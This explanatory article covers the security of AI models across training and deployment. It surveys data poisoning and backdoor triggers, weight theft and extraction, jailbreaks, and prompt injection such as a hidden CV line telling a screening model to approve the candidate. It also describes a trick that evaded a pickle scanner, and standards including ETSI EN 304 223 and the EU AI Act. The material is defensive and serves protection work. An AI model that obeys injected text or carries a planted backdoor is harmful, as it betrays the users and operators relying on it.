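# Securing AI models in training and deployment, and testing them against attack

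## What does it mean to secure an AI model, and against whom?

AI model security is the work of protecting a machine-learning model, its training data and the systems around it from people who want to corrupt it, copy it or turn it against its users. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Its behaviour comes from training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The finished weights hold everything the model can do. An attacker therefore has more targets than in a conventional program. Besides the underlying computers, they can attack the training text, the file of weights and the conversation with the finished model.

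The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its current edition, sorts them by the kind of system, the stage of the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers only attacks that exploit the statistical way models learn from data. Break-ins at the hosting platform are left to older cybersecurity taxonomies, but anyone protecting a real model has to deal with both kinds of attack.

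Attacks on AI systems differ from attacks that people carry out with AI. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 treats securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate but overlapping areas. A criminal who has a chatbot write phishing emails is using AI as a tool, whereas one who hides instructions in an email so that the recipient's AI assistant forwards their inbox is attacking the AI system. Some cases involve both, as when an attacker breaks a model's safety restrictions, which is an attack on the model, and then uses its answer to attack someone else.

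Agents, which are models that take actions through software tools, can do damage that no attacker asked for, so it is also unclear which of their failures count as security problems. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies reserved the term "control incident" for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary had instructed, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If an attacker's hidden instructions caused the action, the agencies count it as instructed, and the case falls under security. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a similar split in its general incident-response guide, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse and malfunction.

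### From web page to running service

A company building a new language model first collects text, mostly from public web pages. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 520 billion weights, which is more than any staff could read. Dataset publishers often supply a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, so the content can change between when the publisher compiles the list and when the company downloads the pages. An attacker who buys one of the listed domains controls what the company downloads from it.

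In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of this text. An attacker who did not tamper with the text during collection now has to reach the training code, the open-source libraries it depends on, or the machines that run it. Small changes there can matter. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that leaves the data untouched. The attacker manipulates the random numbers used in dropout, a routine step that switches off parts of the network at random, and may be able to make a classifier worse at recognising chosen categories.

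Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. People write ideal answers for the model to imitate. Other people compare answers, a second model is trained to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning pushes the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. These datasets are much smaller than the web crawl used for pretraining, so each contributor supplies a larger share. Developers may deliberately recruit many contributors, and an attacker can sign up as one of them.

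Customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify four ways to attack a model at this stage. An attacker can slip malicious examples into the fine-tuning data, edit the weights directly, upload data through a provider's fine-tuning service, or publish a sabotaged adapter, a small file of weight changes that other people download and merge into their own models. In their tests, even entirely benign fine-tuning data could weaken the safety training of models that had already been through post-training. They also found that weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models lost their effectiveness on recent open ones. A published attack is therefore weak evidence about models it hasn't been tested on.

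The finished weights sit in files. Whoever copies the files has the model, and whoever alters them alters its behaviour. Merely opening a model file from a stranger can run hostile code on the computer that loads it. The advice in NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the British and American cybersecurity agencies published with foreign partners in 2023, is to treat imported weights as untrusted third-party code, scan them and open them in isolation. The agencies also list prompts, user feedback, logs and internal assessments of a model's unsafe capabilities among the assets to protect. (A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, has since set security requirements across the life cycle.)

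How a company releases a model determines much of what outsiders can do to it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can inspect and modify them. If it keeps the weights private and sells access through an API (an interface that receives queries and returns answers), outsiders can only query the model. Some APIs also return the probability that the model assigned to each token, which gives an attacker more information than the answer alone. Applications then add a system prompt (the application designer's standing instructions), documents fetched while the model runs, and tools such as a browser or an email account. Someone with no account on the service can then influence the model by writing a web page that it will read.

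Updating a model exposes the earlier stages to attack again, because new data comes in from people who have already seen the product. The documented poisonings that Vassilev and colleagues list all targeted systems that kept learning after release. Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay in 2016 after users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Others fed altered samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, so that it would misclassify that family.

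### The main attacks

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret, integrity means a system does what its owner intends, and availability means legitimate users can reach it when they need it. Vassilev and colleagues keep all three but call confidentiality "privacy", which covers both the model's own secrets and those in its training data. For generative AI, they add a fourth category, misuse enablement, in which an attacker gets past restrictions that the owner placed on the model's outputs.

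| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What the attacker wants | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | A model that learns the wrong thing | Integrity; availability if the model becomes useless |
| Theft of weights | The machines or people that hold the file | An exact copy | Confidentiality |
| Model extraction | The API | An imitation, or facts about the weights and architecture | Confidentiality |
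| Adversarial inputs | The model's input | A wrong, forbidden or very costly output | Integrity, availability; also misuse |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads alongside its instructions | Control over what an application does | All three; also misuse |
| Leakage of training data | Usually the API | Records or passages from the training set | Confidentiality |

Data poisoning means putting malicious examples into training data to change what a model learns, and attackers can use it for different goals. Early work on spam filters targeted availability. Researchers wrote spam full of words from ordinary mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Targeted poisoning changes the response to a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, which can be a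 word, a string or a situation. In 2017 Gu and colleagues built the first one, BadNets, by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the attackers' category. Li and colleagues list later kinds of trigger, such as long text templates, topics and cues in another language. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, although researchers have since planted a simple backdoor in language models with about 250 documents.

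Weight theft and model extraction are two ways for an outsider to obtain a developer's work. In weight theft, the attacker breaks into a server or recruits an employee to get the file containing the weights. The copy is exact, and the thief can run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it, and retrain it to remove its refusals. In model extraction, the attacker sends queries as any customer would, then uses the answers to calculate facts about the weights or to train a second model to imitate the first. Locks and access controls that would stop a thief do little against extraction, because the developer's service is to answer queries.

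Extracting a model by querying it usually yields less than stealing it. Vassilev and colleagues report a finding by Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But attackers rarely need an exact or equivalent copy, and a rough imitation may be enough for a competitor. Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of weights, up to mathematical symmetries, from commercial language models. A few methods fall between theft and querying, such as reading a small network's weights from the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware that runs it.

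An attacker can use adversarial inputs without access to training. The attacker alters or constructs an input to make a trained model misbehave, exploiting a weakness that training accidentally introduced. For example, small changes to an image have made classifiers mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. For language models, the familiar form is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions. Some adversarial inputs are meant only to waste computing time.

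Prompt injection exploits the practice of joining trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A candidate hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may obey. David C calls this indirect injection, because the attacker only writes something the system will read. Direct injection comes from the user, who is often the victim of the indirect kind. Injected text can make an assistant forward private emails, falsify a summary or stop using its search tool, which is why the table's entry for prompt injection is "all three".

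Training data can leak because models memorise some passages word for word, and an attacker can get the model to reproduce them. A weaker attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a given record was in the training set, but that is enough to disclose a person's diagnosis if the set consisted of patients with a rare disease. Differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model, protects against membership inference. It does not guarantee protection against model extraction, because it protects the training data rather than the model's weights.

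### Who the attacker is

A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they can access and what they want. For a commercial language model, possible attackers include strangers who publish web pages, paying customers, rival companies, suppliers of data and software, employees, and government-backed intruders. A company may be well protected against a customer who sends odd prompts but have almost no protection against an employee who can write to the training set.

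Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the system as well as what they can access. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little and works through the ordinary interface. In a white-box attack, they know everything, including the architecture and the training data. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a closed model, but researchers assume it to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

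Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour the attacker wants. If a backdoored model gives the planted response to 950 of 1,000 inputs that contain the trigger, the rate is 95%. Its clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which it behaves normally, may still be 99%. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the threat model specifies how many attempts the attacker gets. A jailbreak that works one time in a hundred will probably fail on a single try, but an attacker with 500 independent tries has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

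A low attack success rate is also weak evidence of security if the attacker did not know about the defence. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence try to break it themselves. They observe that new defences often look very powerful, but unforeseen attacks quickly defeat them.

### Where ordinary software security stops

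AI models still need ordinary security. Access controls, isolation and careful handling of third-party files protect the weights from intruders, and an attacker who can log in to the training cluster does not need a subtler method. However, these measures do not address several features of learned systems.

Reviewers cannot tell how a language model will behave by reading its source code. The code mostly describes how to multiply numbers, and it looks the same for a sound model and a sabotaged one. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may not be able to audit a model's weights as they often can open-source software. They also cite theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors that no inspection could detect, though its practicality is unproven.

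Repairing a language model also differs from repairing conventional software. In SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites, the attacker types database commands into a form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat whatever the user typed as data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far and draws no inherent line between data and instructions. Apostol Vassilev of NIST has since proved a broader limit, that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt, as described in EIN Presswire's *NIST Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*. The proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and developers can still make the search difficult.

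David C's remedy is largely conventional engineering around the model. Fixed, non-AI checks should limit what the system can do, and he endorses a rule of thumb from two software developers: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tools the stranger could not use. These limits reduce what an attacker can achieve by fooling the model, but they do not make it harder to fool.

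Testing can miss a backdoor. Poisoning that damages a model's overall performance shows up as lower accuracy, but a backdoored model behaves normally whenever the trigger is absent. A test set without the trigger therefore won't reveal the backdoor, and testers cannot try every word, topic and situation that might be the trigger. Further safety training may not remove backdoors, as some have survived it in experiments. Even a clean result may apply only to the version tested. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that appears benign at full precision but becomes harmful once quantised.

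Incidents are also harder to detect and investigate once a model is in service. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the findings of a May 2026 NIST workshop on AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. Tools that monitor networks, devices and logins may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Disconnecting one machine may not stop a hijacked agent that holds credentials for several other services. Because a model can give different outputs under similar conditions, investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident.

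## What do security standards require at each stage of a model's life?

Standards bodies have begun to turn advice about AI security into numbered provisions that an auditor can check. The main European text is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223), which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted on 8 December 2025. ETSI is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as makers of European standards. The standard applies to AI systems intended for real use, including generative ones, but exempts academics who build systems only for research.

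No company has to follow the standard unless a customer writes it into a contract or a government writes it into law. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, but that deadline binds only them.

### How advice became a standard

Most of the wording predates ETSI's involvement. NCSC and CISA wrote their 2023 guidelines with 21 other agencies and ministries, and with contributions from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agencies reasoned that users of an AI system usually lack the visibility and expertise to judge its risks, so its provider should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the supply chain. They grouped their advice into four areas: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

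The UK government then proposed a voluntary code that could later become the basis for a global standard. Of the 123 respondents to its 2024 consultation, 80% supported the plan. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* came out in January 2025, with an extra phase for the end of a system's life. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and, after national standards bodies had voted, into a European standard. The provisions changed very little between versions.

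The larger change came before ETSI's version, between the 2023 guidelines and the British code. Under the guidelines, a provider that offers an API applies "appropriate controls" against attacks through it. Under the code, the developer "shall apply controls", such as limits on the rate of access. ETSI kept the British sentence word for word.

### Who has to do what

ETSI assigns the work to roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators embed it in their infrastructure and maintain it. Data custodians control permissions for the data and look after its integrity. Most of the duties fall on these three groups, for the benefit of end-users and of "affected entities", people and technologies that may never interact with the system. (ETSI defines affected entities as "not directly affected" by AI systems, which sits oddly with the name.)

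One organisation can hold several roles. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model for its own doctors is both a developer and a system operator, so nearly every provision applies to it. The British code is unlikely to apply to a firm that only resells other people's models, and refers such firms to the government's general codes on software and cyber governance.

The standard has 13 principles in five phases, with 72 numbered provisions under them. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a developer can ignore every "should" and still claim to comply. The provisions divide between these two words as follows.

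| Phase | Principles | Provisions containing "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threat evaluation and risk management; 4. Human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5. Protection of assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing and evaluation | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
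| Maintenance | 11. Updates and patches; 12. Monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements, even though updates reopen a model to attack.

### Design and development

Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and system operators to analyse the threats to their systems. It also recommends that they address AI-specific attacks, such as data poisoning, membership inference and *model inversion*, in which an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs. The examples do not include model extraction. Because addressing AI-specific attacks is only recommended, a company could, on a literal reading, comply with a threat analysis that never considers poisoning.

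The duties that follow from the analysis are firmer. Developers and operators shall revisit it whenever someone introduces or updates a setting (5.1.3-1.1). If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it shall inform the system operators, who shall inform the end-users (5.1.3-2). Developers shall also manage the risk from abilities that an application does not need, such as image and sound input in a model used only for text. A system that connects to other systems shall receive only the permissions it needs to function (5.1.2-6). This is close to David C's advice on prompt injection, but ETSI does not tie permissions to whose text the model is reading.

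ETSI requires API controls that mitigate attacks, and suggests limiting the access rate, though it gives no figure (5.2.2-2). A rate limit slows down a customer who is collecting answers to train an imitation of the model, as well as an attacker who feeds bad examples to a model that learns from its users.

ETSI requires developers to keep separate environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that enforce the separation and give each person or program only the access its task requires (5.2.2-3). Training data from non-public sources must stay inside those environments. An intruder who breaks into the customer-facing service should then be unable to read or change that data. The weights cannot be kept out of the service, because it needs them to run. For weights that could be confidential, ETSI requires only "proportionate protections" (5.2.1-4.2) and leaves the developer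 to decide what is proportionate, even though the weights may have been very expensive to produce.

Data also needs checking and sanitising, and developers shall repeat the checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning (5.2.1-4.1). This provision addresses the way users corrupted Tay.

A developer that shares model components must publish cryptographic hashes for them (5.2.4-1.2). A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single weight in the file produces a different string. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match is strong evidence that nobody has altered the file since the developer computed the hash, but it doesn't show whether the model was already compromised, for example because the developer unknowingly trained it on poisoned text that planted a backdoor.

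According to the provisions on public training data, developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The provisions therefore require developers to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they used it (5.2.4-2). They only recommend recording the details that would make this documentation useful, which are the source, such as the web address of each page, and the date and time of collection (5.2.4-2.1). If a researcher reports that an attacker controlled a certain domain for two weeks in March, a developer that logged addresses and times can check whether it downloaded anything from that domain in those weeks. A developer that noted only "public web crawl, spring 2026" has arguably met the requirement but can't check this.

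The wording is stricter for companies that build on someone else's model, since every supply-chain provision contains a "shall". System operators that choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model must justify the choice in writing and share the justification with end-users. Developers and operators must also re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use (5.2.3-3), instead of relying on its maker's published results.

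### Testing, updates and monitoring

Developers shall ensure that every model, application or system they release has been tested as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1). System operators shall test again before deployment. Neither provision specifies an attack that the tests must include or a result that should stop a release.

The remaining provisions on testing are recommendations. Developers and operators should use independent testers with skills relevant to their systems. Developers should share the findings with operators and check that a model's outputs do not let anyone reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or its training data (5.2.5-4). That check is the closest thing in the standard to a test for model extraction. A developer could comply with the principle on testing even if its own staff did the testing, it kept the findings to itself and it never attempted an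 extraction.

After release, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again (5.4.1-2). ETSI does not define "major", and changes as modest as benign fine-tuning or quantisation can make a model less safe. It seems more natural to read this retesting as recommended rather than required, because the separate recommendation in 5.4.1-2 would otherwise have no purpose. A strict auditor might still argue that an updated model is another released model, which the developer shall test under 5.2.5-1.

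The standard requires system operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies, including changes in behaviour that poisoning might cause. It also requires them to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but only recommends that they be able to restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1). For a poisoned model, that would mean restoring weights from before the poisoning, which may not exist if the bad data entered during pretraining.

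### No pass mark, and no settled way to assess

ETSI comes closest to demanding a result in provision 5.1.2-2, which requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and built to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If the provision is read literally, no language model could comply, given Apostol Vassilev's proof about guardrails. ETSI itself acknowledges in 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after companies have applied controls. The standard sets no figure for any attack, so an auditor has to decide which attacks count, how many attempts the attacker gets and what success rate is tolerable.

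A companion document on conformance assessment, TS 104 216, may cover some of this. ETSI describes it as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems in accordance with the standard. techUK, the British technology trade association, reported that it was still in development in January 2026 in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), which Wired-Gov reprinted. ETSI may have published it since, but this is unconfirmed.

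A common assessment method would help, because without one, two competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. But the method might not specify how strong the controls must be. An assessor can verify that a rate limit exists, that hashes match and that a test report is on file without judging whether the limit is low enough or the tests were adequate.

### What EU law requires

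The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding, and two of its articles contain the main duties to protect models against attack. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and AI used in areas such as recruitment and education. Providers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The Act goes further than ETSI, which only recommends that a threat model address poisoning, but the words "where appropriate" leave providers some discretion.

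Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Providers must evaluate such models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft among the dangers to consider.

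These duties start at different times. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until 2 December 2027, the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 does not apply to a recruiter's CV-screening model, though Article 55 may already apply to the general-purpose model it is built on.

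Complying with EN 304 223 does not by itself establish compliance with the Act. ETSI notes that those the standard calls developers can be "providers" under the Act, and that system operators can be "deployers", or providers if they change the system. ETSI does not match the standard's provisions to the Act's articles. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers if the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

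European standards bodies released a draft of a separate standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, in June 2026. According to the catalogue entry for the German edition, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), its scope closely matches the attacks listed in Article 15. The scope also includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a safeguard adequately achieves its goal. If the final version keeps those criteria and they include measured results, auditors would have a basis for judging safeguards that EN 304 223 does not provide.

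### NIST's unfinished overlays

The United States is instead adapting SP 800-53, NIST's existing general catalogue of security controls. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, tailored to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* is a project to write voluntary overlays for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

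The project changed its name from "Securing AI Systems" to "Super Intelligence Systems" in October 2026, after a presidential order of 29 September told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies for now, according to the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*.

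NIST had aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. When it updated the project page on 20 October 2026, after that fiscal year had ended, the newest document listed was an annotated outline from January. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, and leaves language models for later. The developers' overlay would have to link the control catalogue to NIST's guidance on secure development and on misuse of powerful models, a task that NIST (2025) has marked "resources pending". A company training a language model therefore cannot yet use these overlays as a checklist.

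### What compliance is worth as evidence

Supporters of baseline standards argue first that they help organisations coordinate. Issy Hall of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects organisations to cite the standard in procurement and supplier requirements, and to produce audit evidence more easily. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall also describes the standard's requirements as "clear, testable", which is true of many of them. For example, a hospital buying a model cannot inspect how the supplier trained it, but it can ask for the hashes, data records and incident plan, and check whether they exist.

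Developers also have reasons to adopt a voluntary baseline early. Some safeguards work only if they are in place before anything goes wrong. Records of training data are the clearest example, since nobody can work out years later which version of a web page a crawler downloaded. A voluntary baseline can also become law. Australia's mandatory security rules for smart devices, in effect since March 2026, build on an earlier ETSI baseline, EN 303 645, as IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* notes.

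Critics of this approach object that compliance does not measure resistance to attack. Suppose two developers both limit API access and test before release. One allows each account 1,000 queries a day and finds that a standard set of jailbreaks succeeds 2% of the time, while the other allows 10 million and finds a success rate of 90%. Both have applied a control and carried out a test. An auditor might fail the second developer under the provision on withstanding attacks, but would have to choose the threshold.

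Security standards can reasonably leave out numerical pass marks because published attacks and defences go out of date. A pass mark based on the attacks of 2025 would mostly reward developers for stopping those attacks. But if a standard cannot set a lasting pass mark, a certificate of compliance does not show how well a system resists attack, so buyers need separate evidence from tests in which capable people tried to break it.

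British authorities already seek that kind of evidence in conventional cybersecurity. In September 2026 the NCSC published the first documents for a scheme under which approved firms simulate attacks on high-risk organisations, typically over 8 to 12 weeks and without a fixed script. Mondaq's *NCSC Publishes Guidance And Scheme Documents For Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme* contrasts these simulations with a pass/fail result or a "tick-box exercise". The scheme tests organisations, not AI models. Its closest counterpart in EN 304 223 is the provision on independent security testers, which is a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement.

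## How are training data, model files and weights protected?

ETSI tells developers to document their public training data, publish hashes and keep their environments separate, but leaves most of the engineering to them. Two guides give more detail. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, by the American research organisation RAND, lists controls for the design, develop, deploy and operate stages. Eleven of its 15 families of controls, including access control and data provenance, recur at every stage, because a gap at one stage can undo the work at the others. *AI Model Lifecycle Security Best Common Practices* (2025), by M3AAWG, an industry group that mostly fights spam and malware, concentrates on hashes, signatures and encryption.

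RAND's guide ranks controls by how much risk each might remove. RAND calculated the ranking from two published lists of threats and did not test the controls against attacks, so the guide is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that a control works.

### Training data

A developer can first limit where an attacker could plant malicious text by using only publishers it has contracts with, or sites whose editors review changes. But it is hard to get the trillions of tokens that pretraining needs from vetted sources alone, and even a reputable site can be hacked or have its domain expire.

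The developer can also keep a provenance record for each page, with its address, the time of retrieval and a hash of what the crawler received. M3AAWG requires SHA-256 or a stronger hash for training data. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes of a billion pages fit in 32 gigabytes. Stored copies of those pages, called *snapshots*, would need 100 terabytes before compression, at 100 kilobytes each. Snapshots may also contain personal data that the developer would rather not keep.

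These records don't keep poisoned text out of training. They let the developer find out afterwards whether it got in.

Suppose the owner of a cookery site reports that an intruder controlled one of its pages from 3 to 9 March. The developer searches its crawl log for the page's address, and for any addresses that redirected to it, and finds downloads on 20 February, 5 March and 2 April. Only the March download falls within the reported period, which makes it suspect, but the intruder may have shown the altered text to only some visitors. The owner may also have the dates wrong, so the other two downloads are worth checking too.

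Next, the developer compares the hashes of the February and March copies. If they match, the crawler received the same bytes both times, and the March copy is clean as long as the February copy was. If they differ, the page changed, but the change may be harmless, such as a new advertisement. If the site's owner kept the altered page, the developer can hash that too. A match with the March hash would confirm that the crawler received exactly that version. A mismatch would not show that the March copy is clean, because the intruder could have posted several versions, so somebody has to open the March copy and read it.

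Finding the bad text in the crawl does not prove that a model learned from it. Before training, developers strip out menus and code, remove duplicates and discard pages that look like junk. Cleaning changes a page's hash, so the developer needs a record linking each download to its cleaned document, and each document to the training runs that used it. M3AAWG recommends keeping part of this record by including the hashes and signatures of a model's training data in its metadata. The full record might show that a filter discarded the page, or that two models trained on it. The developer should also search the cleaned text for the planted passage, since other sites may have copied the page.

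A developer that kept only addresses and times could complete only the first step. It would know that it downloaded the page on 5 March and that the copy might have been bad.

Hashes can also block some poisoning before training. The publisher of a list of web addresses can hash every page when it compiles the list, so that anyone who downloads the pages later can reject those that have changed. This defeats an attacker who buys a lapsed domain after publication. It doesn't stop an attacker who altered a page before the publisher hashed it, and it also rejects every page with an innocent update. M3AAWG's guidance has a similar limit because it doesn't cover where and how an organisation obtained its data, so its checks begin after an attacker has already poisoned a web page.

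After collection, the main danger is someone with access to the company's systems. Like ETSI, RAND recommends isolated training environments and *least privilege*, which means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. For example, a researcher who needs to read the cleaned text doesn't need permission to change it. These limits can stop an intruder or a disgruntled employee from adding examples, but not a stranger who puts them on a website, because the company's own crawler collects them. RAND also recommends checking test datasets and model code for tampering during evaluation, because someone who can edit the tests can hide what they did to the model.

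### Model files that run code

Opening a stranger's model file can run hostile code because of the format some models are saved in. For years, users of PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, usually saved their models in Python's "pickle" format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer, including ones that download software or connect to an attacker's machine.

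Attackers have put malicious model files on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models there with harmful code. One of them gave an outside computer remote control of the machine that loaded it. A year later another company, ReversingLabs, described two models that had got past Picklescan, which Hugging Face used to find dangerous pickle files. Their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way and broken the pickle data just after the malicious part. Picklescan reported an error at the break and did not flag the files as dangerous. Python executes pickle instructions one at a time, so it would have run the malicious ones before reaching the break. ReversingLabs thought the two models were more likely a trial of the technique than an active campaign.

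M3AAWG recommends scanning models for hidden code, but these scanners mostly look for functions already known to be dangerous, and an attacker can test a file against a public scanner before uploading it. A safer approach is to use a format that has no instructions to execute, such as Hugging Face's safetensors. Each safetensors file lists the name, type and shape of every block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. PyTorch's developers have also made loading pickle files safer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, the library by default accepts only a restricted set of operations from them, although users can switch the restriction off.

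A safe format covers only the weights file. Some models come with Python scripts that the user has to run, and those can contain malicious code. The format also doesn't change how the model behaves, so a backdoored model saved as safetensors will load without running hidden code but will still have its backdoor.

### Signatures and inventories

M3AAWG advises publishers of training data to post a hash on their website beside the download, but an intruder who controls the website can replace the file and the hash together.

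A digital signature closes that gap. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. An intruder who has the website but not the private key cannot produce a valid signature for an altered file. Users also need to know whose key they are checking, so M3AAWG requires signatures on training data to trace back to a recognised authority that vouches for the owner of each key. Developers should check at training time that a signature has not expired and that nobody has revoked it. Every computer that runs a model must verify the signature on its weights. (M3AAWG makes this check compulsory but only recommends signing the weights in the first place.)

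Signatures do not help if someone steals the private key. Like hashes, they do not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model, and a criminal can sign a malicious model with their own key. A user who verifies a signature learns whose key signed the file but still has to decide whether to trust the key's owner.

An inventory of components lists the libraries, base models, adapters and datasets that went into a system, with their versions. If someone discovers that one version of a library is malicious, the developer can search the list instead of inspecting every machine. The inventory will not reveal a flaw that nobody has reported, and it goes out of date whenever an engineer installs something without recording it.

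Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is replacing third-party software with in-house code, partly written by its Claude models. This exposes the company to fewer outsiders' mistakes or malice, but Anthropic must find and fix the bugs itself. Smaller organisations should probably not imitate it. In its report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) advises organisations with basic security to rely on existing security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add vulnerabilities than remove them.

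### Keeping the weights inside

RAND based its 2024 report largely on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND urged developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, harden the software through which people use them, and hire outsiders to try to steal the weights. It found that none of its priority measures were in wide use at the time, though it thought all of them were feasible within a year.

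Reducing the number of copies matters because a thief needs only one. RAND's later guide lists regular backups among the controls that mitigate model theft, which seems odd because each backup is another copy to guard. Backups do help a developer recover from sabotage.

Applying least privilege to the weights reduces the number of employees who could take them and the number of passwords that would give an attacker access. Most work on a model does not require copying its weights. A researcher can send prompts or start a fine-tuning job through an interface that returns the results but not the weights file. The few people who maintain that interface could still take the weights, and an attacker could exploit a flaw in its code.

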